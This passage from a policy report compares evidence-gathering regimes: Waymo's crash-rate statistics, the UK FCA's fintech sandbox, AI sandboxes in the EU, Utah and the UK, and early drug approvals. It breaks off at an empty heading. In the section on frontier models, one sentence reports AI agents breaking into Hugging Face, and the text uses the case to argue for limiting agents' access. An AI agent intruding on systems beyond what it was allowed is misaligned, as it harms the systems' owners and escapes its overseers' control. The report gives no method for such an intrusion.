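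The most recent peer-reviewed paper that Waymo cites for its method, by Kusano and colleagues at the company, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, reports that the Kusano paper found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims give similar results without relying on police reports. In a study of 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people in newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

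### Independent checks and the human baseline

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 preprint by IIHS researchers (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It uses the crash reports that all robotaxi companies must send to NHTSA. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736 crashes. They read the description of each one and judged that only 22% were crashes a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

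Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That rate is 68% below the human rate, though allowing for chance, the reduction could be from 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that injury crashes were 81% lower, which is very close to Waymo's figure. The agreement matters because the two methods handle unreported crashes differently. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards, while IIHS leaves out the Waymo crashes that people would not have reported.

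They agree less about San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. These figures measure different outcomes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the lower one may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable. IIHS also used human crash rates for the whole urban area, including its quieter parts, whereas Waymo adjusts for its cars driving mostly on busier streets. This probably makes Waymo look worse in the IIHS figures than it should. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, but from too few miles to mean much.

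Streetsblog USA also objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable but says it can't calculate their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average is the right comparison for estimating how a city's crashes would change if robotaxis replaced typical drivers. It is less suitable for deciding how safe a company's cars ought to be, particularly when they replace careful drivers.

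Some flaws in the comparison favour Waymo and others count against it. Its cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash, although the airbag results suggest that this explains little of the difference. The human mileage data don't distinguish day from night, when driving is riskier. Human drivers also fail to report some crashes in which an airbag deploys, and Waymo's method doesn't correct for this. None of these flaws seems large enough to cancel an 80% reduction. The greater concern for regulators is that these checks may not continue. Teoh and colleagues call their own method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows, and IIHS says the federal system can't yet monitor a large expansion.

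### Which outcomes the miles settle

There is now very strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on surface streets in these cities. The evidence is also strong for serious-injury crashes, because even eight or nine would have been far fewer than the expected 58.

The miles driven so far don't settle whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category, and says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference. It expects fewer deaths because its cars don't speed and have no drunk or distracted drivers. Its researchers also simulated fatal crashes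 that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

This is reasonable evidence, but a regulator who relies on it is using serious injuries and simulations as substitutes for data on deaths. A car that prevented most ordinary crashes but occasionally failed at high speed could do well on injuries and badly on deaths. Waymo's record on surface streets shows no sign of this so far.

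### A good average and a bad setting

Suppose a fleet drives 99% of its miles on streets where it crashes 90% less often than human drivers, and 1% in a setting where it crashes ten times as often as they do. Its overall crash rate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.2 of the human rate. The company could truthfully report 80% fewer crashes even though its cars were dangerous to everyone in that setting.

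Waymo's published average is even less informative about the problem that got its cars barred from California's freeways, because it excludes freeways. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who also work for Waymo, have calculated human crash rates for freeways, but the company says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The danger can also come from a manoeuvre rather than a kind of road. In 2024 a Waymo car that might have driven down the middle of an alley for years without trouble hit a utility pole there while pulling over, after its software had given poles a low damage score.

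The 3/n rule still works for a particular setting if n counts encounters instead of miles. To show that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closed lane in 100, a company needs about 300 encounters without a mistake. To show fewer than one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. A few hundred million miles of ordinary driving can't replace these encounters, but a company can stage many closures on a test track or in simulation. The DMV could use this method to set its conditions for Waymo's return to the freeways.

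### Old miles and new software

The rule also assumes the car stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software and is adding new vehicles. In July 2026 Waymo said it had begun driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a specialist on board. Most of its 271.3 million miles came from earlier versions of the system.

Waymo combines the miles driven by different versions of its system because splitting them would make the results less certain. It points out that researchers who study automatic emergency braking routinely combine several manufacturers' systems. Combining the miles is a fair way to measure what the technology has done so far. But a single update can introduce a fault that could not have shown up in the earlier miles, which matters to a regulator deciding whether to allow the next version.

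After a software update, the time needed to gather new safety evidence depends on the outcome being measured. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in early 2026. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, so even if Waymo released a new version every month, a serious deterioration would show up within weeks. But a month without a death would rule out only death rates above about 18 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human rate. A company releasing monthly updates would replace its software many times before it had driven enough miles to draw useful conclusions about deaths.

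Waymo's totals show no clear deterioration. Subtracting the December 2025 figures from those for June 2026 gives about 0.61 injury crashes per million miles in the newer period, compared with 0.71 before. The rate of airbag crashes rose from 0.28 to about 0.32. Chance could explain both changes, and the June figures include Atlanta, which the December ones left out. Old miles are still useful when updates are small and the company retests the system each time, but they are evidence about the company's methods as much as about the car now on the road.

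### How many lives waiting might cost

This caution does harm if the cars are already safer than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves examined the effects of waiting in a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good: Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model had 500 scenarios, which varied when the cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast they improve.

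Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of the scenarios over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths in some scenarios, though the long-term difference was small in others.

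If cars that are 10% safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would prevent about 1% of road deaths, or roughly 350 a year when about 35,000 people were dying annually. The model's largest estimates of lives saved are much higher because it assumes that cars improve with experience on the road, so an early start brings nearly perfect cars sooner and to more people. Gans similarly assumes that society learns about AI by using it. If engineers could learn as much from simulation and test tracks, waiting would cause far fewer deaths.

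The model also depends on someone knowing that the cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, while showing a 75% reduction would take several hundred million. The stricter standard may lead to more deaths, but it is much easier to check, and a regulator who tried to apply the 10% standard might approve a car that was 10% worse. Kalra and Groves's argument therefore works better as a reason not to demand perfection than as a release test.

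Public reaction could reverse the benefit too. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that anger over a crash by a "not-quite-there technology" might stop the whole industry. Cruise and Uber each ended their robotaxi efforts after one notorious crash, though money was also a factor. A model that counts deaths and assumes steady adoption will miss some of this risk, which is largest when companies release cars that drive only slightly better than people.

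Waymo's results give some evidence of the harm that delay can do. If its human baseline is right, its cars have about 310 fewer injury crashes than human drivers per 100 million miles. Waymo's claim that "at least 841 people" have avoided injury so far is too strong, because 841 is its central estimate of avoided crashes and some passengers might otherwise have taken a train. But a regulator who kept these cars off ordinary city streets until their death rate was certain would probably allow hundreds of avoidable injuries. The figures include no freeway miles, so they can't show how the freeway ban affects injuries.

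## Regulatory sandboxes in finance and AI

A customer may not learn for years that a loan or a pension was a bad deal, so financial regulators often have to judge a new product with little evidence about its effects. In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm may test a product under relaxed or clarified rules for a limited time. More than 95 other regulators have since copied it, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* review. Several governments now want sandboxes for AI.

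### How the FCA's sandbox works

Before the sandbox, a start-up needed full authorisation to test a regulated product, even on ten customers. It also had to describe exactly how the product would work, although it expected to change the product after seeing how people used it. Fahy, who studied the sandbox for a doctoral dissertation at Utrecht University, found that few firms would spend that much time and money on a small trial.

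The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) sets out five entry tests. A firm must carry out or support financial business in the UK, offer something genuinely new, identify a benefit to consumers, show that it needs the sandbox, and be ready to start. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, its current guide for applicants, also discourages firms that want an official endorsement more than a trial. Staff first screen each application, and firms that fail this screening can't appeal. A panel of senior officials then decides on the rest, usually within another 8 to 12 weeks.

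Most start-ups accepted into the sandbox need a restricted authorisation, which limits the number or type of customers they may serve. The FCA can also waive some of its own rules, give a firm individual guidance or promise in writing not to take enforcement action over the test. It can't exempt anyone from financial legislation, and it has no power over tax or privacy law. A test normally lasts about six months. Every firm has a case officer and a plan for closing the test early with as little harm to customers as possible.

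Other safeguards depend on the product. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the market value without interest, so the FCA made it hold extra capital in case the sales fell through. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee refunds for lost transfers. Another firm testing automated financial advice sent customers a report immediately but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable, so that a qualified adviser had time to check it.

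After the test, the firm reports its results to the FCA and can apply to have the restrictions removed. The sandbox is therefore a form of staged approval, like California's, but it limits customers rather than roads and weather.

### From application to market

The first two cohorts of the FCA's sandbox attracted 146 applications. The FCA accepted 50 firms, or 55 by its later count, and 41 had tested or were testing by October 2017. Nine never started, some of them because they couldn't find the partners they needed. In the first cohort, 69 firms applied and 24 got in. Three quarters of those 24 finished their tests, and about 90% of the firms that finished were continuing towards a wider launch, or roughly 16 of the 69 applicants.

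The FCA had received 629 sandbox applications and accepted 172 (27%) by the end of 2023, according to figures it released under freedom of information law. It accepted a third of applicants to the seven cohorts that ran until 2021, and has mostly accepted a smaller share since it began taking applications all year round. In the year to March 2026 it received 142 applications and accepted 14, though some may still have been awaiting a decision.

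Many firms accepted into a sandbox never test their product. Only 44% of accepted wholesale firms, which don't deal with ordinary consumers, ran a test. Among firms that wanted to record investors' shares of a fund as digital tokens, 25% did.

The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) compared firms in the sandbox's first cohort with those the FCA had turned away. About two years later, 76% of the accepted firms were still active in the UK, against 57% of the rejected ones. With 24 accepted firms and 45 rejected ones, that gap isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The FCA had also picked the firms it thought had better proposals, so some of them would presumably have outlasted the rejected firms without its help.

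According to the same review, the FCA decided authorisation applications from some kinds of sandbox firm in about 60% of the normal time. That figure excludes the weeks of help those firms received before they applied. The main difficulty, which the FCA acknowledged, is that it can't know how any of these firms would have done without the sandbox.

### Two studies of what the sandbox did for firms

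Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, tried to separate the sandbox's effect from the FCA's choice of firms. The first five cohorts entered at different times between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that the FCA would accept later. Their sample contained 56 start-ups. In simplified form, they estimated

funding of firm f in quarter t = β × (1 if f has entered by t, otherwise 0) + θ_f + τ_t + error,

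where θ_f captures everything about a firm that stays constant and τ_t captures whatever affects all firms in that quarter. The coefficient β is then the change in funding that follows entry.

Firms raised about 15% more capital in the two years after they entered the sandbox. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about half, up 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%. The researchers found almost the same results when they matched 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 fintech companies that never entered but resembled them in age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender.

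The change in probability is the more reliable of the two figures. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, so the researchers added 1 to each amount before taking its logarithm. A percentage effect calculated this way depends partly on whether money is measured in dollars or millions of dollars. But the researchers got similar results with other methods that allow for many zeros.

Smaller and younger firms benefited most, and the effect was strongest soon after entry. Firms whose chief executives had a background in law or financial regulation gained less. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that acceptance reassured investors who knew little about a firm, and that case officers saved inexperienced founders some legal costs. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, also reports higher survival rates and more patents.

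Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, are less convinced that the sandbox helps the firms in it. They paired sandbox start-ups with similar high-growth companies, using 46 pairs to compare company accounts and 38 to compare fundraising. Sandbox firms did better than the companies they were paired with, but they found no evidence that sandbox firms did better after entering than before. We would expect this result if the FCA mainly selects promising firms.

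The disagreement is hard to settle because thirty-eight pairs of firms may be too few to detect a real improvement. Cornelli and colleagues deal with selection better by comparing accepted firms with one another, and they found no sign that funding was rising before firms entered the sandbox. But a founder may well apply just when the company is ready to expand, in which case some of the new money would have come anyway.

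Hellmann and colleagues did find a benefit to other companies. After one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry, and they raised more money. Rivals may have learned from the first firm what the FCA would allow. But the same pattern would appear if the industry was already growing quickly.

### What funding and survival leave out

A firm's funding and survival are proxies for what a financial regulator is supposed to achieve. Investors back companies they expect to be profitable, and a company can profit by overcharging customers who don't understand its product. If a test revealed that a product hurt customers and the firm closed, the sandbox would have done its job, but the survival rate of its firms would fall. A sandbox that never stopped any product could therefore look better on this measure than a strict one.

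Estimating how much harm the sandbox prevents would require comparing complaints, losses and compensation among customers of sandbox firms with those among customers of similar firms that took the ordinary route. Showing that it improves regulation would require identifying rules that changed because of a test and checking whether the new versions worked better. Cornelli and colleagues say the sandbox was too young for them to assess its effects on consumers or financial stability. The FCA could not quantify its effect on competition.

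Some tests did measure what happened to customers. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tried an app that used automatic rules to help people save, and FCA behavioural economists helped plan the trial. Customers who used the rules saved around 20% more than similar people outside the trial. This was useful evidence about one app, but most firms were testing whether their technology worked, whether anyone wanted the product and whether it was legal.

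The FCA also said that its experience with the tests proved "invaluable" when it developed a framework for cryptoassets. This is a regulator's opinion of its own programme, and it doesn't show whether the framework was any good. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, reviewed the first decade of sandboxes and concluded that the available evidence shows benefits for participating firms but doesn't show how sandboxes affect regulation more broadly. That seems a fair reading of the studies so far.

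### Capture, secrecy and special treatment

Fahy interviewed 21 fintech firms, 15 of which had been in the sandbox. They said they did most of the legal work themselves. A firm would propose how existing rules applied to its product and write the test plan and the list of risks, and FCA staff would respond with broad hints. Nearly all of this happened before the test began. This is efficient because the firm knows its product best, but it also lets the firm shape the standard it will have to meet. Fahy notes that regulators took a similar approach to new financial products before the 2008 crisis.

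The interviews also contain some evidence against capture by start-ups. Firms complained that the FCA wouldn't compromise on actual rules, and several said it made them give customers paper documents because established companies had always done so. If anyone had too much influence over that requirement, the established companies did.

Fahy's concern about "pseudo-experiments" is harder to answer. The FCA never intended its tests to be scientific. It picks the firms from volunteers, the trials are small, and most have no control group. Officials who watch a product work well for six months may still think they understand its risks, and the FCA has cited sandbox tests in its policy papers. A test with a few hundred willing customers in a good economy may be a poor guide to how a loan product will perform in a recession.

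The FCA promises to keep each firm's proposal confidential, and a firm whose test fails doesn't have to explain why in public, so other companies can make the same mistake. But fewer start-ups would apply if competitors could read their plans. The FCA has published some general lessons, including a frank account of how banks refused to open accounts for sandbox firms. It could also publish anonymous descriptions of failed tests after a year or two while still protecting trade secrets. These descriptions would be more useful than further case studies of successful firms.

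Critics on both the left and the right object to giving sandbox firms special treatment. *The Sandbox Paradox*, a law review article, reports the concern that firms facing less liability may take risks at their customers' expense. Companies outside the sandbox also have to compete with rivals that received free advice and the regulator's implied approval. The FCA's customer limits and compensation requirements partly answer the first objection. The second is weaker if the sandbox caused the growth that Hellmann and colleagues found among other start-ups.

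### AI sandboxes that help firms comply

More than half of the firms Fahy interviewed said their sandbox tests were wholly or mainly about whether they could offer the product legally. Some had no clear rules to follow and wanted the FCA to tell them what compliance would involve. Sandboxes like this help firms obey the law, while others suspend a rule to see what happens without it. The two kinds produce different evidence, and AI sandboxes include both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide, of which 31 were national ones focused on AI.

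The European Union's AI sandboxes mainly help companies comply with the rules. Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one, where companies can develop, train and test a system under supervision before selling it. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that a company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines and can use its sandbox records to help show that it complies with the Act. The company still has to pay for any damage it causes to other people. The main relaxation of the rules lets companies reuse personal data for certain projects in the public interest.

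The Act also requires the authority to write an exit report on what each company did and learned, but the report becomes public only if the authority and the company both agree. National authorities must publish at least a summary of their annual reports, including incidents and lessons. If they do this properly, the EU will have a better public record than the FCA has produced.

So far there is little to report. The original deadline for setting up the sandboxes was 2 August 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), which draws on research for the European Parliament, says that a year before that date only Spain had a working sandbox, with 12 high-risk systems in it. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, moved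 the deadline to 2 August 2027.

The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office open a sandbox for the whole bloc, with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. CMS, a law firm, wrote before the amendments passed that this sandbox would operate from 2028. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), ACT, a trade group for app developers, welcomes another change that gives companies more room to test high-risk systems in real conditions outside any sandbox. That may be convenient for its members, but it will also give companies less reason to join a sandbox.

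The delay also leaves companies only four months between the new sandbox deadline and 2 December 2027, when the duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring begin. A six-month test that started on the day of the deadline would end two months after the start of the duties it was meant to prepare the company for.

### AI sandboxes that suspend a rule

Utah has gone further than the EU in letting AI do things that the law would otherwise forbid. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, can sign an agreement that changes how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited period. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the office can do this only if the agency that regulates the industry takes part.

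Utah made its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company must have a procedure for passing serious cases to a trusted adult. If the app has conversations that would require a therapist's licence, the company has 30 days to correct the problem. Before the agreement, the office's director told Fierce Healthcare that he expected a phased rollout, starting with a small group of students. Utah then made an agreement with Dentacor, whose software helps diagnose dental conditions.

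The most ambitious trial began in January 2026, when Utah allowed Doctronic's AI to renew routine prescriptions. The agreement lasts 12 months (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). According to HIT Consultant, the state plans to assess how promptly patients get refills, whether they keep taking their medicine, how satisfied they are, what the service costs and how often something goes wrong. These measures are much closer to the outcomes that matter than the FCA's investment figures. The 12 months are not yet over, so Utah can't have complete results.

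The evidence available at the start was weaker. Deseret News (2026) reports that Doctronic had given the state a comparison of its AI with human clinicians on 500 urgent care cases. But renewing a prescription is a different task from diagnosing a new illness. Even if the AI had made no dangerous mistakes in those 500 cases, the 3/n rule would exclude only error rates above about 1 in 170, and a service that renews thousands of prescriptions needs a much lower rate.

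On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state's licensing division was a party to the pilot agreement, but most of the board that deals with doctors' licences still had doubts three months into the trial. A sandbox that suspends a safeguard should probably get the views of the people who administer that safeguard before the first patient takes part.

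Utah has since made another 12-month agreement, with Legion Health. The Utah Department of Commerce stresses that such agreements don't endorse a company's technology. This warning is sensible because Cornelli and colleagues found that investors in Britain seemed to treat acceptance into a sandbox as a sign of quality, and patients may do the same.

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a federal regulatory sandbox for AI. Under the bill, AI companies could ask the White House science office to arrange for agencies to waive or modify regulations for two years at a time, up to a total of ten. Companies would have to report harmful incidents and explain how they would control risks, and Congress would receive an annual report on the waivers. The bill has not become law, so it has produced no waivers or data. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking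 the SANDBOX Act* (2025) favours AI sandboxes but argues that the United States needs a better design, and suggests learning from other countries.

Ten years is too long for an experiment, because the product could become entrenched before an agency tried to restore the rule. A two-year waiver that ended unless the company produced good evidence would be easier to defend.

The UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025. It would relax particular rules for supervised trials of AI products in fields such as healthcare and transport, and a successful trial could lead to a permanent change in the law. The government asked for views on whether it or regulators should run the lab. The proposal included no trial results. How useful the lab is as a source of evidence will depend on details such as whether companies must publish failures and whether anyone outside the government checks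 the data.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, calls regulatory sandboxes a convenient way to evade consumer protection and other laws. Allen thinks it would be "foolhardy" to rush into sandboxes that roll back legal protections to help generative AI. These objections are stronger against Utah's model than against the EU's. But a waiver can show whether a safeguard is unnecessary, which help with compliance can't do because every company still has to follow the rule. Utah may learn whether patients do as well without a doctor's signature on each renewal, if it has enough patients and a suitable comparison group.

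### Frontier models are hard to confine

The FCA can limit a test because it usually knows who might lose money and roughly how much. If a firm offers home loans to 50 customers, officials can work out the largest likely loss and make the firm hold enough capital to cover it. But a frontier model has thousands of uses, and the people it harms may never have heard of it. Someone who used it to spread a disease or attack a power grid could cause more damage than any company could pay for.

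Small trials are also bad at finding rare misuse. Suppose one in a million users would try to build a weapon with a model's help. A trial with 10,000 ordinary users would have about a 1% chance of including one, while a release to 100 million people would include about 100. If the developer vetted the trial users, as it probably should, the chance of seeing any misuse would be even lower. The regulator could therefore learn almost nothing about the danger that worried it most, even if the trial had no problems.

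A limit on users doesn't necessarily limit what an AI agent does, either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customers. A regulator would need to restrict such agents' access to the internet, money and other software, and check that the restrictions worked. No exit plan would work for open-weight models after release.

Sandboxes can also be too slow. A company may have replaced its model by the time it has waited three months for admission, tested for six months and spent another three writing its report. Waymo's software updates raise the same problem, but a new version of a frontier model may have abilities that the old one lacked.

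Sandboxes look more useful for products built on AI models than for the models themselves. Doctronic's AI performs one task, renewing prescriptions, for patients Utah can follow and under an agreement the state can end. The results could help Utah write rules for automatic renewals, but they would provide very little evidence about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

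A compliance sandbox could also help governments design process rules for frontier developers. For example, several developers could spend six months following the same draft rule requiring an independent risk assessment, while officials recorded how many staff hours it took, whether it delayed a release and whether it uncovered anything the company had missed. Officials could also plant a few mock incidents to see whether developers reported them in time. With so few frontier developers, the results would be closer to case studies than to statistics, but producing them would not require exposing the public to extra risk.

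Suspending rules is less useful for frontier models, because governments have few substantive rules on them to suspend. The EU's planned sandbox gives priority to smaller companies and isn't designed mainly for frontier developers. Even a well-run sandbox would have to leave some questions to controlled evaluations, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because no regulator would want to test that on real customers.

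## Early approval of medicines with proof to follow

Financial regulators rarely find out whether a sandbox test left customers better off. Drug regulators normally require evidence that a medicine helps patients before it goes on sale. A company first gives a new drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to look for side effects and find a safe dose. It then tries the drug on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. The last step is usually a large randomised trial, which compares patients assigned by chance to the drug with others assigned to a placebo or the existing treatment. *The Iterative Development of Medicines*, a paper on European drug regulation, estimates that the whole process takes more than ten years and costs around $1 billion.

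Many people with a fatal disease can't wait ten years for a new medicine. Since 1992 in the United States and 2006 in the European Union, regulators have let companies sell some medicines on early evidence and finish the proof afterwards. They have done this hundreds of times, so we can check how often the proof followed.

### Adaptive licensing and the European pilot

Eichler, Oye and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive licensing*, objected that an ordinary drug licence is a single yes-or-no decision. When an experimental drug is approved, officials and doctors start to treat it as fully vetted, although the evidence is the same as it was the day before. Eichler and colleagues preferred a series of decisions, with new data before each one. Under the usual plan, described in *Hurdles and delays in access to anti-cancer drugs in Europe*, the regulator approves the drug early for a restricted group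 of patients, the company gathers more evidence, and the regulator then adjusts the licence, normally to let more people use it.

A drug for a chronic disease might go first to patients who have tried every existing treatment without success. They have the most to gain, and if the drug turns out to be harmful, it will have harmed fewer people. But doctors can generally prescribe an approved drug to patients outside the approved group, so the limit works only if doctors and insurers respect it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can more easily enforce its limit keeping robotaxis off freeways.

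The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested the idea between 2014 and 2016 under the name adaptive pathways. It asked companies to propose drugs in development that could be approved first for a small group of patients, along with a plan for collecting evidence after approval. Patients and the national bodies that assess whether a drug is worth paying for would help shape the plan. According to EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, companies sent 62 applications and the agency chose 18 for detailed meetings. Only seven had reached formal advice by the end. The agency told most applicants to use the ordinary route.

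The EMA concluded that all these parties could agree in advance on how to study a drug throughout its life. But the pilot ended at the advice stage, so it couldn't show whether a company would carry out its plan or whether patients would benefit.

Critics thought the scheme would lower standards. The European Consumer Organization saw risks for patients, and Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses treatments, set out its objections in Medical Xpress' *Adaptive pathways* (2016). The EMA answered that a drug's benefits would still have to outweigh its risks in the approved group, and that the evidence plan would become legally binding. The number of applicants the EMA turned away also suggests that the pilot wasn't easy to enter.

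The German institute's complaint about data was harder to answer. Companies were supposed to fill many of the gaps with records from routine care. The EMA's own final report found that most of their plans were "vague" about why they would collect these records, and gave even less detail on how the records could confirm that a drug worked. The institute pointed out that the EMA had no method of its own and had kept the details of the seven test cases confidential. It wanted the agency to pause and rethink. Pink Sheet's *EMA Defends Adaptive Pathways Against Fresh Attack Following Pilot Report* says the EMA dismissed a call to stop taking applications until it had better evidence on how to use such data.

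Routine records are weak evidence because doctors and patients choose who gets the drug. If healthier patients are more likely to take it, those who take it will do better than those who don't, even if it does nothing. Researchers can adjust for age or earlier illness, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

### Conditional authorisation in the European Union

The pilot relied on existing law, mainly the conditional marketing authorisation. The EU can grant one for a medicine that meets an unmet need when the benefit of having it sooner outweighs the risk of acting on incomplete data. It lasts a year, and the company must apply to renew it annually until it has supplied the missing evidence.

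By the middle of 2016 the EU had granted 30 conditional authorisations. Eleven had become standard authorisations, after about four years on average, and 17 were still conditional. Companies had given up the other two for commercial reasons. The EU had not revoked any, which could mean either that regulators had chosen well or that they were reluctant to take a drug away.

The EU gave early approval to Lartruvo, a drug for soft-tissue sarcoma, in November 2016, after a randomised trial of 133 patients in which those who took it lived almost a year longer. In January 2019, results from a second trial of about 500 patients showed no benefit, and the EU revoked the approval that July. Less than three years passed between approval and revocation because the company had started the second trial before the drug was approved.

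Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease, took much longer. Both the EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it early approval in 2016. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the drug's follow-up trials showed no reduction in deaths or liver transplants. A comparison with untreated patients from real-world records did show an improvement, the kind of conflict that worried the EMA's critics. The EU revoked the authorisation in 2024. The FDA refused full approval but left Ocaliva on sale while it looked at more data, then found further safety problems and had the company withdraw it in late 2025.

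The yearly renewal may have made the European decision easier. In the EU, a company must apply each year to keep its early approval, whereas in the United States an early approval lasts until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it.

### Surrogate measures and accelerated approval

The FDA created its accelerated approval programme in 1992. A drug qualifies if it treats a serious disease, offers something that existing treatments don't, and improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will feel better, function better or live longer. Some drugs qualify on an early clinical result instead, such as a delay in birth. The company must then run a confirmatory study. If the study confirms the expected benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a full one.

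For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Another surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Companies can measure both much sooner than they can show that patients live longer.

Regulators need evidence that when a treatment changes a surrogate, the outcome changes too. A correlation between the two isn't enough. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A large randomised trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. Regulators have that evidence for LDL cholesterol and heart disease, and accept lower LDL cholesterol as grounds for full approval.

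In a review for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US group that assesses the value of drugs, Kaltenboeck and colleagues also point out that a surrogate predicts a drug's benefits but not its harms. The FDA gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials didn't confirm a worthwhile benefit, and patients lived no longer, partly because the treatment itself killed some of them. The FDA removed breast cancer from the drug's approved uses in 2011.

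### HIV drugs

Early approval worked best for HIV, the disease that led to it. In March 1996 the FDA gave accelerated approval to the drug indinavir because it lowered the amount of HIV in patients' blood and raised their count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Results from a randomised trial of 1,156 patients came less than a year later. Of the patients who took indinavir with two older drugs, 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those who took only the older drugs. The US death rate from HIV nearly halved between 1996 and 1997.

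The approval gave patients the drug about a year before there was proof that it worked, at a time when HIV was killing more than 30,000 Americans a year. The proof came quickly because people with advanced HIV became ill or died so soon that researchers could see the drug's effect within months.

HIV research also showed that surrogates can mislead. Concorde, a trial reported in 1994, tested the older drug zidovudine in people who had no symptoms yet. Those who started it at once had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but after three years they were no more likely to be alive. The amount of virus in the blood proved a better guide, and the FDA came to accept it for full approval. Regulators were right to act early on the 1996 drugs, partly because trials kept testing the surrogate as well as the drugs.

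Outside cancer, the programme's longer record is fairly good. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 drug uses approved between 1992 and 2018. The FDA converted three quarters of them to full approval, and patients got the drugs about four and a half years sooner. But one in five confirmatory studies failed to meet the FDA's requirements, and the FDA often added serious safety warnings after drugs went on sale. Only one approval ended because the drug didn't work, and that took more than 11 years.

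### What happened to the drugs approved early

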